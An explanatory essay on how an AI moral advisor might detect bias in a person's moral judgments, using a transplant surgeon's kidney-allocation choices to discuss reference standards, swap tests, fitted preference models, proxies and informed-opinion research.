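# Choosing a standard of moral correctness for an AI advisor that corrects biased judgments

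## What a moral advisor compares a judgment with

An AI moral advisor comments on a person's moral judgment and leaves the decision to that person. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed such advisors for people who face hard moral choices, often under time pressure. One proposed use is to warn people when their judgment is biased. To do that, an advisor must compare the judgment with a standard, such as the person's own considered views, other people's views, expert opinion, or a moral principle. These standards can conflict, and there is no settled view of which one an advisor ought to use.

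Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, describe a case they heard from a kidney transplant surgeon. The surgeon woke at 3 a.m. to the news that a kidney donor had died in a car crash. The chances of a successful transplant were falling, so the surgeon had only a few minutes to choose which patient would receive the kidney. The surgeon was groggy, had no time to review the charts and presumably liked some of the patients more than others.

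Suppose the surgeon settles on patient A and then runs an AI model that has learned from her answers to hundreds of kidney dilemmas. The model predicts that she would choose patient B if she were free of ignorance, confusion and bias. On Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's view, she now has reason to stop and reflect, and to ask others for help if there is time, but she still has to decide. If the model had predicted patient A, she would have had reason to be more confident. How much weight she should give the disagreement depends on what the model's prediction is based on.

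### Advising and deciding

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) distinguishes moral advisors, which support a human user, from autonomous agents, which act in the user's place. The difference depends more on how people use a system than on how engineers build it. *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* (Herzog, 2021) contrasts a "moral calculator", which helps people deliberate, with a "moral replica", which would copy one person's moral stances so that a chief executive, for example, could have it run whole branches of a business. The surgeon's model is built much like a replica, since it learns from her judgments. It is an advisor only because she reads the output and then makes her own choice. If tired surgeons came to accept every output, the model would in effect be making the decisions, and Herzog expects economic pressure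 to push users in that direction.

Advice can help even when the user rejects it. *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making* (Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu, 2022) considers a system that shows how much weight it gave to a patient's autonomy and to the patient's good. An ethics committee that disagrees with the recommendation can then see where it disagrees and explain its own weighting to the patient. A system that allocated kidneys by itself would skip this step. The University of Alabama at Birmingham uses organ allocation as its example in an account of a *Nature* paper by its researcher May and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere. According to that account, people need evidence that a model is morally competent before they rely on it for such a decision.

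### Bias and noise

A bias is a systematic error in which something that should not affect a judgment pushes it in the same direction each time. The surgeon has a bias if she likes patients who chat with her in the clinic and so ranks them higher whenever a kidney arrives. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg count a moral judgment as biased when it results from a cognitive bias or from a feature, such as race, religion or attractiveness, that should not affect it. Saying that a feature should not affect a judgment is a moral claim, so nobody can identify a bias from the surgeon's record of choices alone.

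Noise is unsystematic variation, where the same person, or similar people, judge the same case differently for no good reason. Decisions about who should get a kidney vary a good deal. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to choose between the same pairs of fictional patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In one pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years, while patient B would gain 20 years, had no elderly dependents and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work after the transplant. On this pair, answers split 53% to 47%, and the average participant departed from their usual choice about one time in seven. On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, people rarely changed their answers. In *Moral Change or Noise?*,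 Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. These participants changed their answers to a repeated pair about 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

Some of this variation looks like thinking rather than noise. In the interviews reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants seemed to simplify their decision rule over time, while others changed in ways that looked random. Some apparent noise may also be bias. Boerstler and colleagues shuffled which patient appeared on the left, so a participant who consistently leaned towards the left-hand patient would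 have looked erratic.

Still, an advisor can detect noise without an outside standard. If the surgeon chooses A on Monday and B on Thursday, nothing relevant has changed and the two patients are not tied, then one of her answers is wrong, even if the advisor can't tell which. The same check may miss bias, because a surgeon who always favours the talkative patient is consistent.

### The gap and the error

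So the advisor needs a reference standard, which is whatever it compares a judgment with to decide whether the judgment is correct. One possible standard is the choice the hospital's ethics committee would make between A and B. Ground truth is a stricter notion. It is a correct answer that someone can establish independently of the judgments being tested. If the surgeon predicts that patient A's body will accept the kidney, a later biopsy can show whether she was right without relying on her opinion, but it can't show whether A should have received the kidney.

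Two quantities are easy to run together:

measured gap = judgment − standard

actual error = judgment − correct answer

Subtracting the second from the first gives

measured gap = actual error − (standard − correct answer)

The term in brackets is the standard's error. The gap equals the judgment's error only when this term is zero, meaning the standard is correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the surgeon scores each patient's claim to the kidney from 0 to 100, and that the correct score for patient A is 60.

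| Case | Surgeon | Standard | Measured gap | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standard is correct | 70 | 60 | +10 | +10 |
| The advisor reports an error where there is none | 60 | 50 | +10 | 0 |
| The advisor misses an error | 70 | 70 | 0 | +10 |
| The advisor reports the wrong direction | 55 | 50 | +5 | −5 |

The last row is perhaps the worst of these, because the surgeon already scores the patient too low and the advisor's report would lead her to lower the score further.

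A single gap between the surgeon's score and the standard's also mixes bias with noise. Averaging over many comparable cases removes most of the noise and leaves the surgeon's average error minus the standard's. If the standard comes from people who share her liking for talkative patients, the bias cancels out and the advisor reports no bias, however many cases it has. At 3 a.m. the surgeon gives no scores and only chooses A or B. If exactly one choice is right, she and the standard disagree when one of them is wrong, and agree when both are right or both are wrong.

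Scientists who calibrate instruments face the same difficulty. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines *measurement error* as the measured value minus a reference value. The error is known if the reference is a value fixed by convention, but not if it is the unique true value. A moral advisor can always choose a conventional standard and compute a judgment's distance from it to any precision, but this doesn't show how far the standard is from the truth.

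### Why cancer screening is different

Demaree-Cotton and colleagues use lung cancer screening to draw the contrast with medicine. Developers train a screening system on a large set of scans, each labeled with whether the patient had cancer. Some are early scans on which radiologists saw nothing, but later information established that the cancer was there. Because the labels come from what happened to the patients and not from what the radiologists thought, the system can learn patterns that radiologists miss and become more accurate than they are.

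Ethics has no such later information. Meier and colleagues proposed training an advisory system on the verdicts of clinical ethics committees. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues reply that such a system could at best learn to emulate the committees. They allow that this would still help when no committee can meet, as in the surgeon's case, and that pooling verdicts from many committees might do better than any one of them. By the identity above, pooling reduces noise in the standard and biases peculiar to one committee, but not a bias common to all of them. Weights that work in easy ethical cases, where committees reach a settled verdict, may also fail to carry over to the hard cases where a doctor most wants advice, whereas signs of lung cancer probably look much the same in the next patient.

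The contrast is only partial, because moral judgments about who should receive a kidney rest partly on predictions. Doctors can check a forecast of organ rejection against what happens to the patient who receives the kidney, though they never observe what would have happened if the other patient had received it. The step from the forecasts to a choice between the two patients is hard to check.

Researchers often write as though they had moral ground truth. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models and found that 52 compared the models' verdicts with some reference standard, ranging from the answers of paid crowd workers to the judgments of experts. Snoswell and colleagues think moral ground truth is generally out of reach except in extreme cases, because reasonable people disagree on most complex questions. In *Metaethical Perspectives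 on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) make a related criticism of the use of the Moral Machine, an online game in which people choose whom a self-driving car should spare. Its data show how a certain set of people answered on average, which LaCroix and Luccioni call a "mere proxy" for what is right.

One response is to do without labels. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) describes a test of whether a model picks out the same moral features of a situation after changes that should make no moral difference. The test needs no verdict on the whole case, but it does require deciding beforehand which changes make no moral difference. It therefore still relies on a standard, though a narrower and less disputed one.

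### What "correct" could mean

A patient either has lung cancer or does not. Whether there is a similar fact about which patient should get this kidney is a question for metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true. The answer affects what we can conclude from other people's agreement. Suppose nine of the surgeon's ten colleagues would choose patient B.

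A moral realist believes that there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks. On this view, the nine colleagues' agreement is evidence about those facts, but it is weaker evidence if they copied one another or picked up the same mistake in training. A constructivist believes that the correct answer is the one a suitable reasoning procedure would produce, such as reasoning from principles that nobody could reasonably reject. On this view, nine quick opinions roughly indicate what the procedure would produce, and agreement reached under the procedure's conditions would count for much more.

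A relativist takes "correct" to mean correct by the standards of some person or community. If the colleagues belong to the relevant community, their agreement is good evidence of its standards and may even help constitute them, while agreement among outsiders shows only the outsiders' standards. An expressivist holds that someone who says B should get the kidney is expressing an attitude, not reporting a fact. The nine votes show that the attitude is common. They give the surgeon a reason to reconsider if she respects how her colleagues form their attitudes, say because they had slept and read the charts.

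LaCroix and Luccioni argue that if moral realism is false, there is no ground truth against which to benchmark an AI system, and that people who build such benchmarks take realism for granted. Their argument works against a benchmark that claims to record facts independent of everyone's outlook. It is less effective against the idea of correcting a bias, because constructivists and relativists also think that the surgeon can get the answer wrong, and an expressivist can criticise a judgment that the surgeon would drop after reading the charts. Error theorists are harder to accommodate because they hold that all moral claims are false. On their view, an advisor could still measure how far the surgeon's judgment is from the one she would make after reading the charts, but there would be no correct answer. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg rely on what the other views share. They observe that most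 people, including many who deny that morality is objective, accept that ignorance, confusion and prejudice distort moral judgments, and criticise other people's judgments on those grounds.

### Four candidates

An advisor could compare the surgeon's judgment with four main standards. The first is her own idealized judgment, the one she would make if informed, clear-headed and impartial. The second is the judgments of a population, such as the general public or the patients on the waiting list. The third is the judgments of experts, such as transplant physicians or an ethics committee. The fourth is a principle, for instance that the kidney should go where it adds the most years of life; some philosophers would appeal here to an ideal observer, an imagined judge with full information and no partiality.

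These candidate standards can lead to different judgments about who should get a kidney. According to Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, most kidney exchanges use medical compatibility, age, health, organ quality and time on the waiting list. They report that many people in their team's surveys would also consider a patient's dependents, any record of violent crime and any misbehaviour that caused the disease. If the surgeon chooses patient A because A has three young children, an advisor that uses the exchanges' criteria could report a bias in favour of parents, while one that uses the respondents' views might find nothing to correct.

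## How an advisor could detect a systematic bias

A surgeon who picks patient A because A has three young children may be biased, or she may just think that children should count. To tell which, an advisor needs a list of the features that should and should not affect the decision, and a way to find out which ones do affect her choices. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would get the list from surveys and then fit a statistical model to her choices. Their method was largely a plan when they published it in 2021, with some preliminary survey results.

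### From a survey to a model of one person

Researchers start by asking people which features of a patient should influence who gets a kidney and, as a separate question, which should not. The features that people agree should not influence the decision are the excluded features. The researchers then merge different names for the same feature, clarify vague answers, and add features from moral philosophy that respondents might not think of in a few minutes. This editing can introduce the researchers' own assumptions, so they show the edited list to new respondents, who may add or remove items, and repeat this step if necessary.

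In the preliminary surveys, the vast majority of respondents wanted organ allocation to ignore a patient's wealth, race, religion, gender, politics and sexual orientation, as well as whether the patient relied on government assistance. Almost all said that urgency, time on the waiting list, the chance of a successful transplant, age, health and life expectancy should count. They disagreed about mental health, criminal records and dependents. An advisor would therefore have grounds to object if the surgeon favours rich patients, but the surveys don't settle whether she may favour patients with dependents.

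Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think people are better at naming the features that matter than at reporting how much each should count. Researchers therefore pose cases in which features conflict. *AI Methods in Bioethics* (Skorburg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer, 2020) gives the example of choosing between a 34-year-old patient with two dependents who had three alcoholic drinks a day and a 46-year-old patient with one dependent who did not drink. One such choice reveals little, but researchers can use hundreds of them to estimate roughly how much drinking a person will overlook to favor a younger patient. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also let participants flip a coin, which helps show which differences they find too small to matter. The number of possible conflicts grows exponentially with the number of features, so researchers can pose only some of them.

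The last step is to fit a model to one person's answers. Boerstler and colleagues and Keswani and colleagues both use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the weighted differences between the two patients:

log(chance of choosing A ÷ chance of choosing B) = sum over features of weight × (A's value − B's value)

If the surgeon's weight on a year of life gained is 0.1, ten extra years add 1 to a patient's total, so she chooses that patient over an otherwise identical one about 73% of the time. Researchers fit the weights on some of her answers and check them on the rest.

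Fitting a model to each person seems worth the effort. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) reports that individual models predicted choices better than group models in two datasets. Keswani and colleagues found that a small language model trained on everyone's pooled answers predicted individuals' answers less accurately than models trained on each person's answers separately.

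### What she says and what she does

An advisor can compare the weights the surgeon states with the weights in the fitted model, which best predict her choices. As an example with invented numbers, suppose she divides 100 points among four features, and the model's weights, rescaled to total 100, differ from hers.

| Feature | Stated weight | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 50 | 45 |
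| Years on the waiting list | 30 | 20 |
| Risk of rejection | 20 | 15 |
| Dependents | 0 | 20 |

The last row looks like a bias she would disown, but there are more ordinary explanations. For example, patients with young children were probably younger than the rest, so if the model learned from her past patients, it may have attributed to dependents the weight she gave to age. Keswani and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing most of their fictional patients' features at random and independently of one another, so that parents in the study are no younger than anyone else.

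The model may also have the wrong mathematical form. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports on 2024 interviews with 20 members of the US public, who were asked which features should count and talked through three choices between patients. Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that don't fit a simple weighted sum. Three considered whether a patient had dependents, but not how many. Others gave weight to waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Some thought dependents mattered only if the patient, or the child, was young.

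Suppose the surgeon also considers whether a patient has dependents, but not how many. A weighted-sum model fitted to her choices will put some positive weight on each child and predict that she prefers a parent of three to a parent of one. If she shows no such preference, an advisor that relies on the model will report that she departed from her own values, even though she followed her rule exactly. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg expect complications of this kind. In their example, a patient has many children but also a conviction for child abuse, so the children may count for less or not at all. They hope that machine learning can capture more such interactions than people can, though not all of them.

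Stated weights aren't very reliable either. Most of the interviewees liked the idea of weighing features, but they could only rank them, not assign numbers. Many also confused how they had chosen with what policy they would recommend. One participant had said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, then noticed while comparing two patients that the hours were affecting the choice. The participant then revised the statement, deciding that the hours were a fair sign of quality of life.

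A gap between stated and fitted weights gives the surgeon a reason to re-examine both. Skorburg and colleagues say that if people consistently state that race or religion should not count, but the model shows that it does, researchers should change the model so that it no longer uses that feature. This is reasonable where the conviction is firm and widely shared. The case for such a change is much less clear when the feature is whether a patient has dependents, although a few interviewees suspected that they might favour parents because they were parents themselves, and hoped that an AI would be more objective.

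### Swapping one feature

In a swap test, the advisor changes one feature of the patients, holds everything else fixed, and checks whether the surgeon's choice follows that feature. The test doesn't depend on her account of herself. Suppose the advisor shows her 200 pairs of patients who differ only in postal code, with the patient from the richer area on the left in a random half of the pairs, and she chooses that patient 124 times.

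If she were indifferent to postal code, the expected number would be 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. The result is 24 above expectation, so

z = (124 − 100) ÷ 7.1 ≈ 3.4

An indifferent surgeon would score this far from 100, in either direction, less than once in a thousand tests. The calculation assumes that her answers are independent, which is doubtful if she notices by the tenth pair what the test is about, so in practice an advisor would need to scatter the pairs among many ordinary cases.

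The same data give a rough estimate of the effect's size. In the Bradley–Terry model, the weight on living in the richer area is log(124 ÷ 76), or about 0.49. If a year of life gained has a weight of 0.1, the richer postal code counts as much as nearly five years of life. A patient from the poorer area who would gain three more years than a rival from the richer one gets the kidney 45% of the time, instead of the 57% expected if postal code had no weight. This conversion assumes that the surgeon decides by a weighted sum of features. Some of the interviewees said they would use certain contested features only to break ties. A surgeon who treats postal code that way will look biased when the patients are otherwise identical and show no bias when they differ. An advisor can check for this by repeating the swap with patients who also differ in years gained.

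Detecting a small bias takes a lot of data. If the surgeon picked the patient from the richer area 55% of the time instead of 62%, the expected z would reach 2 only after about 400 pairs. Participants in the kidney studies judged 60 pairs in a session. An advisor could pool answers from many surgeons, but it would then learn about surgeons on average rather than about her. If it tests 20 features and reports every z above 2 or below -2, it should expect about one false alarm even from a surgeon with no biases.

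None of this shows that the influence is wrong. The argument that she is biased has two premises:

1. The postal code changes which patient she chooses.
2. The postal code should not change which patient she chooses.

The swap test supports only the first premise. The surgeon might dispute the second by replying that the patient from the richer area lives closer to the hospital, and that a kidney becomes less viable with every minute. The advisor could state the travel time for both patients and run the test again, but she may infer something else from the address that nobody thought to state. To the extent that wealth influences her, the surveys support the second premise, since most respondents thought wealth should not count. But Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say explicitly that a survey can show only which features people think should count. If the surgeon herself agrees that wealth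 should not count, the advisor can rely on her view instead of the survey.

### Repeating a case

An advisor can learn how much the surgeon's choices vary at random by showing her the same pair twice. It needs to know this to interpret any of her other choices. The best evidence on kidney choices comes from the two studies that repeated the same pairs across sessions.

Boerstler and colleagues ran two experiments and analysed the participants who had answered at least half of the 600 questions, 19 in one experiment and 52 in the other. In the larger experiment, only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six repeated pairs. On the contested pairs, some people were perfectly consistent and others were about as inconsistent as if they had chosen at random. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. On the pair that split 53% to 47%, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they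 departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. They also had to confirm each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time. They changed their answers more when their own fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. This is a problem for fitting models, because close calls are also the cases that reveal most about a person's weights.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person, from different sessions, agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, only slightly more than the 73% for models of two different people. Much of the disagreement between models of the same person probably comes from fitting each model to so few answers, because when the researchers ran the same procedure on simulated participants who followed a fixed rule, the models agreed on only 89% of pairs. An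 advisor that refits its model every week would therefore mistake some fitting errors for changes of mind.

Keswani and colleagues analysed 404 of the 1,410 people who began the larger study, and grouped them by how stable their answers and fitted models were. Both were relatively stable for 147 people, and neither was for 153. For the unstable group, one kind of personal model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher, and in three of four comparisons that rate rose with time since training. The participants who simplified their decision rule may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they cared about, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that one can't tell which from choices alone. Participants in both studies were all laypeople judging fictional patients, so a transplant surgeon's judgments may well be more stable.

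Suppose she departs from her usual choice on about one close call in seven. A single disagreement with her model at 3 a.m. is then weak evidence that anything has gone wrong. Over 50 such nights, an advisor should expect about seven departures, so it should check which patient each one favours. If the departures are random and equally likely to favour the talkative patient or the quiet one, all seven will favour the talkative patient about once in 128 times.

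Repeating a case can also expose a bias directly if the advisor changes how the case is presented. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compares human and AI choices between kidney patients, cautions that both humans' and AIs' answers can shift with framing, wording and response format. If the surgeon favours whichever patient she reads about first, reversing the order will show it. This is a swap test with order as the swapped feature, and hardly anyone would dispute that order should not decide who gets a kidney. For such cases, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest predicting what a person would judge after seeing both versions.

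### Why a constant bias leaves no trace

It is tempting to think that a model trained on enough of the surgeon's judgments would eventually separate her values from her biases. It can't do this without help. Let f(x) be the score she tends to give patient x, R(x) the correct score, and b(x) her bias:

f(x) = R(x) + b(x)

On any given day her answer is f(x) + e, where e is noise. With enough cases and a flexible enough model, the model's prediction approaches f(x). What remains after subtracting the prediction from her answer, called the residual, is then

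[R(x) + b(x) + e] − [R(x) + b(x)] = e

The bias has cancelled out. It is constant in the sense that it pushes her the same way whenever the same case comes up, so the model learns it along with everything else. (A push that is equal for every patient is harmless here, because it cancels when she compares A with B.)

A more sophisticated analysis of the same data would not help. Suppose she gives ten extra points to patients who chat with her. This could be a ten-point bias, if chatting is irrelevant to the correct score, or no bias, if friendliness deserves ten points. Both descriptions imply the same answer to every case she could judge, including cases she hasn't seen, so her answers can't be used to choose between them. The same holds for any way of dividing f into a correct part and a biased part.

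What breaks the deadlock is a premise from outside the data. Let z be a feature, such as the wealth of a patient's neighbourhood, and suppose that the correct score does not depend on z. Then for two patients who differ only in z,

f(x, rich) − f(x, poor) = b(x, rich) − b(x, poor)

The correct score appears in both terms on the left and cancels out. The swap test measures this difference, so it can reveal a bias even though nobody knows the correct scores. The test is valid only if z does not affect the correct score.

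An advisor that knows only which features to exclude can detect when the surgeon uses one of them, but it can't detect when she gives the wrong weight to a feature that everyone agrees is relevant. Suppose she gives years of life gained twice the weight they deserve. The correct score also depends on years gained, so if the advisor varies the years, R and b change together, and the advisor can't tell how much of her response is excessive. To detect this error, it needs a standard that specifies the weights.

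Biases that come and go are easier to detect. If the model learned from answers she gave when rested, the gap between her choice at 3 a.m. and the model's prediction is, on average, her night-time bias minus her daytime bias. The advisor can therefore detect whatever bias tiredness adds, but it will miss her liking for talkative patients, which she also has at noon, unless someone has put that on the list of excluded features.

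### What a model of a judge does remove

A model of a person's judgments can be more accurate than the person. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on a personality questionnaire. The 861 patients came from seven hospitals and clinics. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear model that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the 11 questionnaire scales, without using the patients' diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's predictions correlated 0.31.

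The gain is small, and in two of the seven samples the typical psychologist did better than the model, once by a clear margin (0.20 against 0.13). Goldberg argues that a model which learned only from a psychologist could still beat that psychologist because people get bored, tired and distracted and so apply their own strategy unevenly, while the model applies it the same way every time. The results for the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings support this explanation. The average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a model of the average did no better, at 0.33, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the noise.

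His equations show what the model leaves in place. Setting aside a small term for patterns that a linear model misses,

psychologist's accuracy ≈ G × P × C

model's accuracy = G × P

Here G is how closely the psychologist's weighting of the scales matches the weighting that best predicts the diagnoses, P is how well the scales predict the diagnoses, and C is how consistently the psychologist follows their own weighting. (Goldberg uses other letters.) For the typical psychologist these were 0.68, 0.46 and 0.77. The model applies the psychologist's weighting with perfect consistency, so C drops out but G stays the same. If a psychologist misreads one of the scales and so has a low G, the model has the same low G.

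In the surgeon's case, removing noise can even make matters worse. In the 200 pairs of patients that differ only in postal code, she chose the patient from the richer area 124 times. A model that uses her weights to predict her more probable choice selects the patient from the richer area all 200 times. If she follows its advice, she will favor the richer area in every such pair, rather than in 62% of them.

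Goldberg could calculate G because he had the diagnoses. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* describes an earlier and stronger result, Paul Meehl's 1954 review of studies in which linear models predicted outcomes better than the intuition of presumably skilled clinicians. Those models took their weights from the outcomes, so they could correct a clinician's weights as well as inconsistency. Nobody has outcomes that show who should have received a kidney, and a model of the surgeon can learn only from her choices.

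### Proxies for excluded features

The simplest way to keep an excluded feature out of a judgment is to hide it. If participants in a survey don't know a patient's race, race can't influence them directly. But Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that other features, such as postal codes, correlate with race and wealth and can indirectly introduce the same bias. A feature that stands in for another is called a proxy.

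Hiding race from the model can preserve most of the surgeon's bias and extend it to other patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the patients in the north of a city are Black and 20% of those in the south, and that the two groups are otherwise alike. The surgeon scores Black patients ten points lower and pays no attention to where anyone lives. Her scores will average eight points too low in the north and two points too low in the south, so a model that has postal codes but no data on race will learn to score northern patients six points lower than southern ones. That penalty also applies to white patients in the north, whom she would have treated fairly. If the data include race, the model can attribute the ten points to race and nothing to the postal code, and deleting the race term then removes the bias. So the repair that Skorburg and colleagues suggest works here only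 if race was in the data when the researchers fitted the model.

An advisor needs data on patients' race to detect racial bias in who gets a kidney. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would measure indirect bias by comparing a Black patient's chance of getting the kidney with a white patient's, other features being equal. They note that the system as a whole needs access to the features it is supposed to ignore. One part can use them to look for bias, while the part that recommends a patient does not use them.

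Comparing patients whose other features are equal can conceal a bias, because some proxies are also good reasons. Almost everyone in the surveys thought that time on the waiting list should count. Yet Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg observe that some patients have waited longer because better doctors diagnosed them earlier, and access to better doctors plausibly goes with wealth. If the advisor compares only patients who have waited equally long, it will miss this advantage. But if it ignores waiting time, it will count a legitimate reason as a bias. The surveys list waiting time among the features that should count and wealth among those that should not, but they leave open how to treat extra waiting time that results from wealth.

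The surgeon's liking for talkative patients would be harder to detect in practice. A hospital probably has patients' postal codes on file, but charts don't normally record who chats in the clinic. An advisor could test for this bias only if somebody had already suspected it and started noting which patients were talkative.

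## The person's own corrected judgment as the standard

An advisor can't detect the surgeon's constant biases from her choices alone, so it needs another premise. The least intrusive source is the surgeon's own values. On this view, her judgment is mistaken when it departs from what she cares about, and an advisor shouldn't hold her to any further standard. Engineers then don't have to decide which moral theory is true. The surgeon also has a reason to listen, because she can't dismiss the standard as someone else's opinion.

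### An advisor that takes its principles from the user

*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) starts from small failures, such as when someone who cares about the environment throws a cup in the wrong bin because she doesn't know what the cup is made of or where the bin's contents go. It proposes software that takes the user's moral criteria as input, gathers the facts those criteria make relevant, and ranks the options by how well they meet the criteria. A user without worked-out criteria could answer questions about various situations, and the software would infer some rules from the answers. Users could also pick a ready-made version, such as a Catholic one with criteria from a Catholic expert.

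Suppose the surgeon enters the principle that a kidney should go to whoever would gain the most years of life. At 3 a.m. the software goes through the charts that she has no time to read and ranks patient B first, because B would gain eight more years than A. Its verdict has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". The verdict can be wrong if the forecasts are wrong or if it doesn't follow from the principle, and people can check both to some extent. The software does not assess whether years of life are what matters.

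Giubilini and Savulescu model the advisor on Roderick Firth's ideal observer, whose verdicts would not vary with the user's values. They let their advisor's verdicts vary in order to respect the user's autonomy, although they call relativism indefensible. They describe the user-relative advisor as a practical first step towards something less relative.

The conditional form works only if the principles are precise enough. If the surgeon enters "years of life first, then waiting time" and the software applies that rule literally, a patient who would gain one extra month of life gets priority over a patient who has waited ten years longer. She would probably reject that result, which suggests that the rule didn't quite match her own principles. To state them more accurately, she would have to say how much each feature counts, and most of the people interviewed about kidney allocation could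 only rank the features.

### Predicting an informed and unconfused judgment

In Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's proposal, the surgeon doesn't have to state any principles. The software predicts which patient she would choose if she were informed, unconfused and impartial, and that predicted choice is the standard. This is a stronger form of correction because it could overrule any principles she states as well as the choices she makes.

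To estimate the effect of ignorance, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest either testing how much participants know about the situation or giving them different amounts of information (none, some, a moderate amount or a lot). The second method is more convincing if researchers assign the amounts at random, because people who already know a lot about kidney disease, such as nurses, may also have different values. If a participant's judgment changes with more information, the original judgment depended on not having it. If the new information is relevant and the participant sees it as relevant, everyone should agree that the informed judgment is better, or at least closer to the participant's real values.

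Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would estimate confusion by varying the complexity of the choice. Participants might compare patients who differ in three, six or nine features, or choose among nine patients instead of two. Suppose the surgeon gives a patient's drinking a lot of weight when she sees nine features and hardly any when she sees three. She may have been overwhelmed and seized on something simple. But one of the extra features may have been a record of missed dialysis sessions, which she reasonably took, together with the drinking, as a sign that the patient wouldn't keep to the medication. They admit that confusion is hard to distinguish from this sensitivity to context. Randomly varying which extra features appear could help separate the two. If the weight on drinking rises with any six extra features, confusion is the more likely explanation, but if it rises only when missed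 sessions are among them, she is probably responding to the context.

These experiments also fall short of a standard for one person because they measure only the average shift across participants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of uninformed participants choose patient A and 45% of informed participants do. At least 15% of people would then change their choice on learning the facts, but the share could be as high as 95%, if 55% would switch from A to B and 40% from B to A. The experiment therefore doesn't show which way the surgeon's choice would shift. To find out, researchers would have to give her the same cases many times, with and without the information. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg present all of these as rough suggestions, and they had not tried every one.

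### Informed opinion on the death penalty

The model for this kind of prediction is a claim that US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall made in *Furman v. Georgia* in 1972. He argued that Americans knew almost nothing about capital punishment and would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable" if fully informed. Four years later, in *Gregg v. Georgia*, he considered whether events had undercut his conclusion that the death penalty was unconstitutional, and stood by it.

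Vidmar and Sarat (1976) tested the claim about informed opinion in *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment*. Clarke, Lambert and Whitt (2001) describe the design in *Executing the Innocent*. In a one-hour session, 181 randomly chosen residents of Amherst, Massachusetts, answered questions about their knowledge and attitudes and read one of four essays. One essay attacked the argument that executions deter crime. Another covered racial discrimination, botched executions and the psychological effects of years on death row. A third combined the two, and a control essay was about something else. Support for the death penalty fell substantially, but the information did not turn a majority against it.

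Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg write that this study confirmed Marshall's hypothesis. Clarke and colleagues more cautiously call the support "tangible, if qualified". Vidmar and Dittenhoffer (1981), in *Informed Public Opinion and Death Penalty Attitudes*, took the Amherst result to suggest that polls of an informed public would show more opponents than supporters. Opponents could outnumber supporters without being a majority if enough people were undecided. Vidmar and Dittenhoffer then ran their own test in Canada, and American researchers followed with tests on students who took whole courses on the death penalty.

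| Study | Participants | Information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vidmar and Sarat, 1976 | 181 residents of Amherst | One short essay | Substantial fall in support, no majority opposed |
| Vidmar and Dittenhoffer, 1981 | 39 Canadian students | A 3,500-word essay, library readings and group discussion | About half in favour before; 24% in favour and 71% opposed after |
| Bohm, Clark and Aveni, 1991 | 272 students in Alabama, 190 of them on the course | A 40-hour course | Modest fall in support, majority still in favour |
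| Wright, Bohm and Jamieson, 1995 | 106 students, 38 of them on the course | A course on the death penalty | Slight fall in support |

The Canadian study is the outlier and the smallest. Its 39 participants were volunteers, and only some of them were in the informed group. The amount of information can't easily explain the difference, because the Alabama students had 40 hours of it and most still supported the death penalty. Those students had also chosen their course, so they may have differed from their peers to begin with. Researchers have continued to test Marshall's claim, including Harmon, Falco and Taylor (2022) in *The Impact of Specific Knowledge on Death Penalty Opposition* and Harmon, Taylor and colleagues (2024) in *Does depth of information matter?*

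Marshall himself expected retributivists, who support the death penalty because they think murderers deserve it, to be almost impossible to persuade. In Amherst, participants who strongly endorsed retribution barely changed their views, and Bohm and colleagues found the same in Alabama. More recent evidence suggests otherwise. In *Examining the differential effects of information about the death penalty on retributivists*, Watamura, Ioku and Mukai (2023) report four pre-registered experiments in Japan, which they present as refuting Marshall's expectation.

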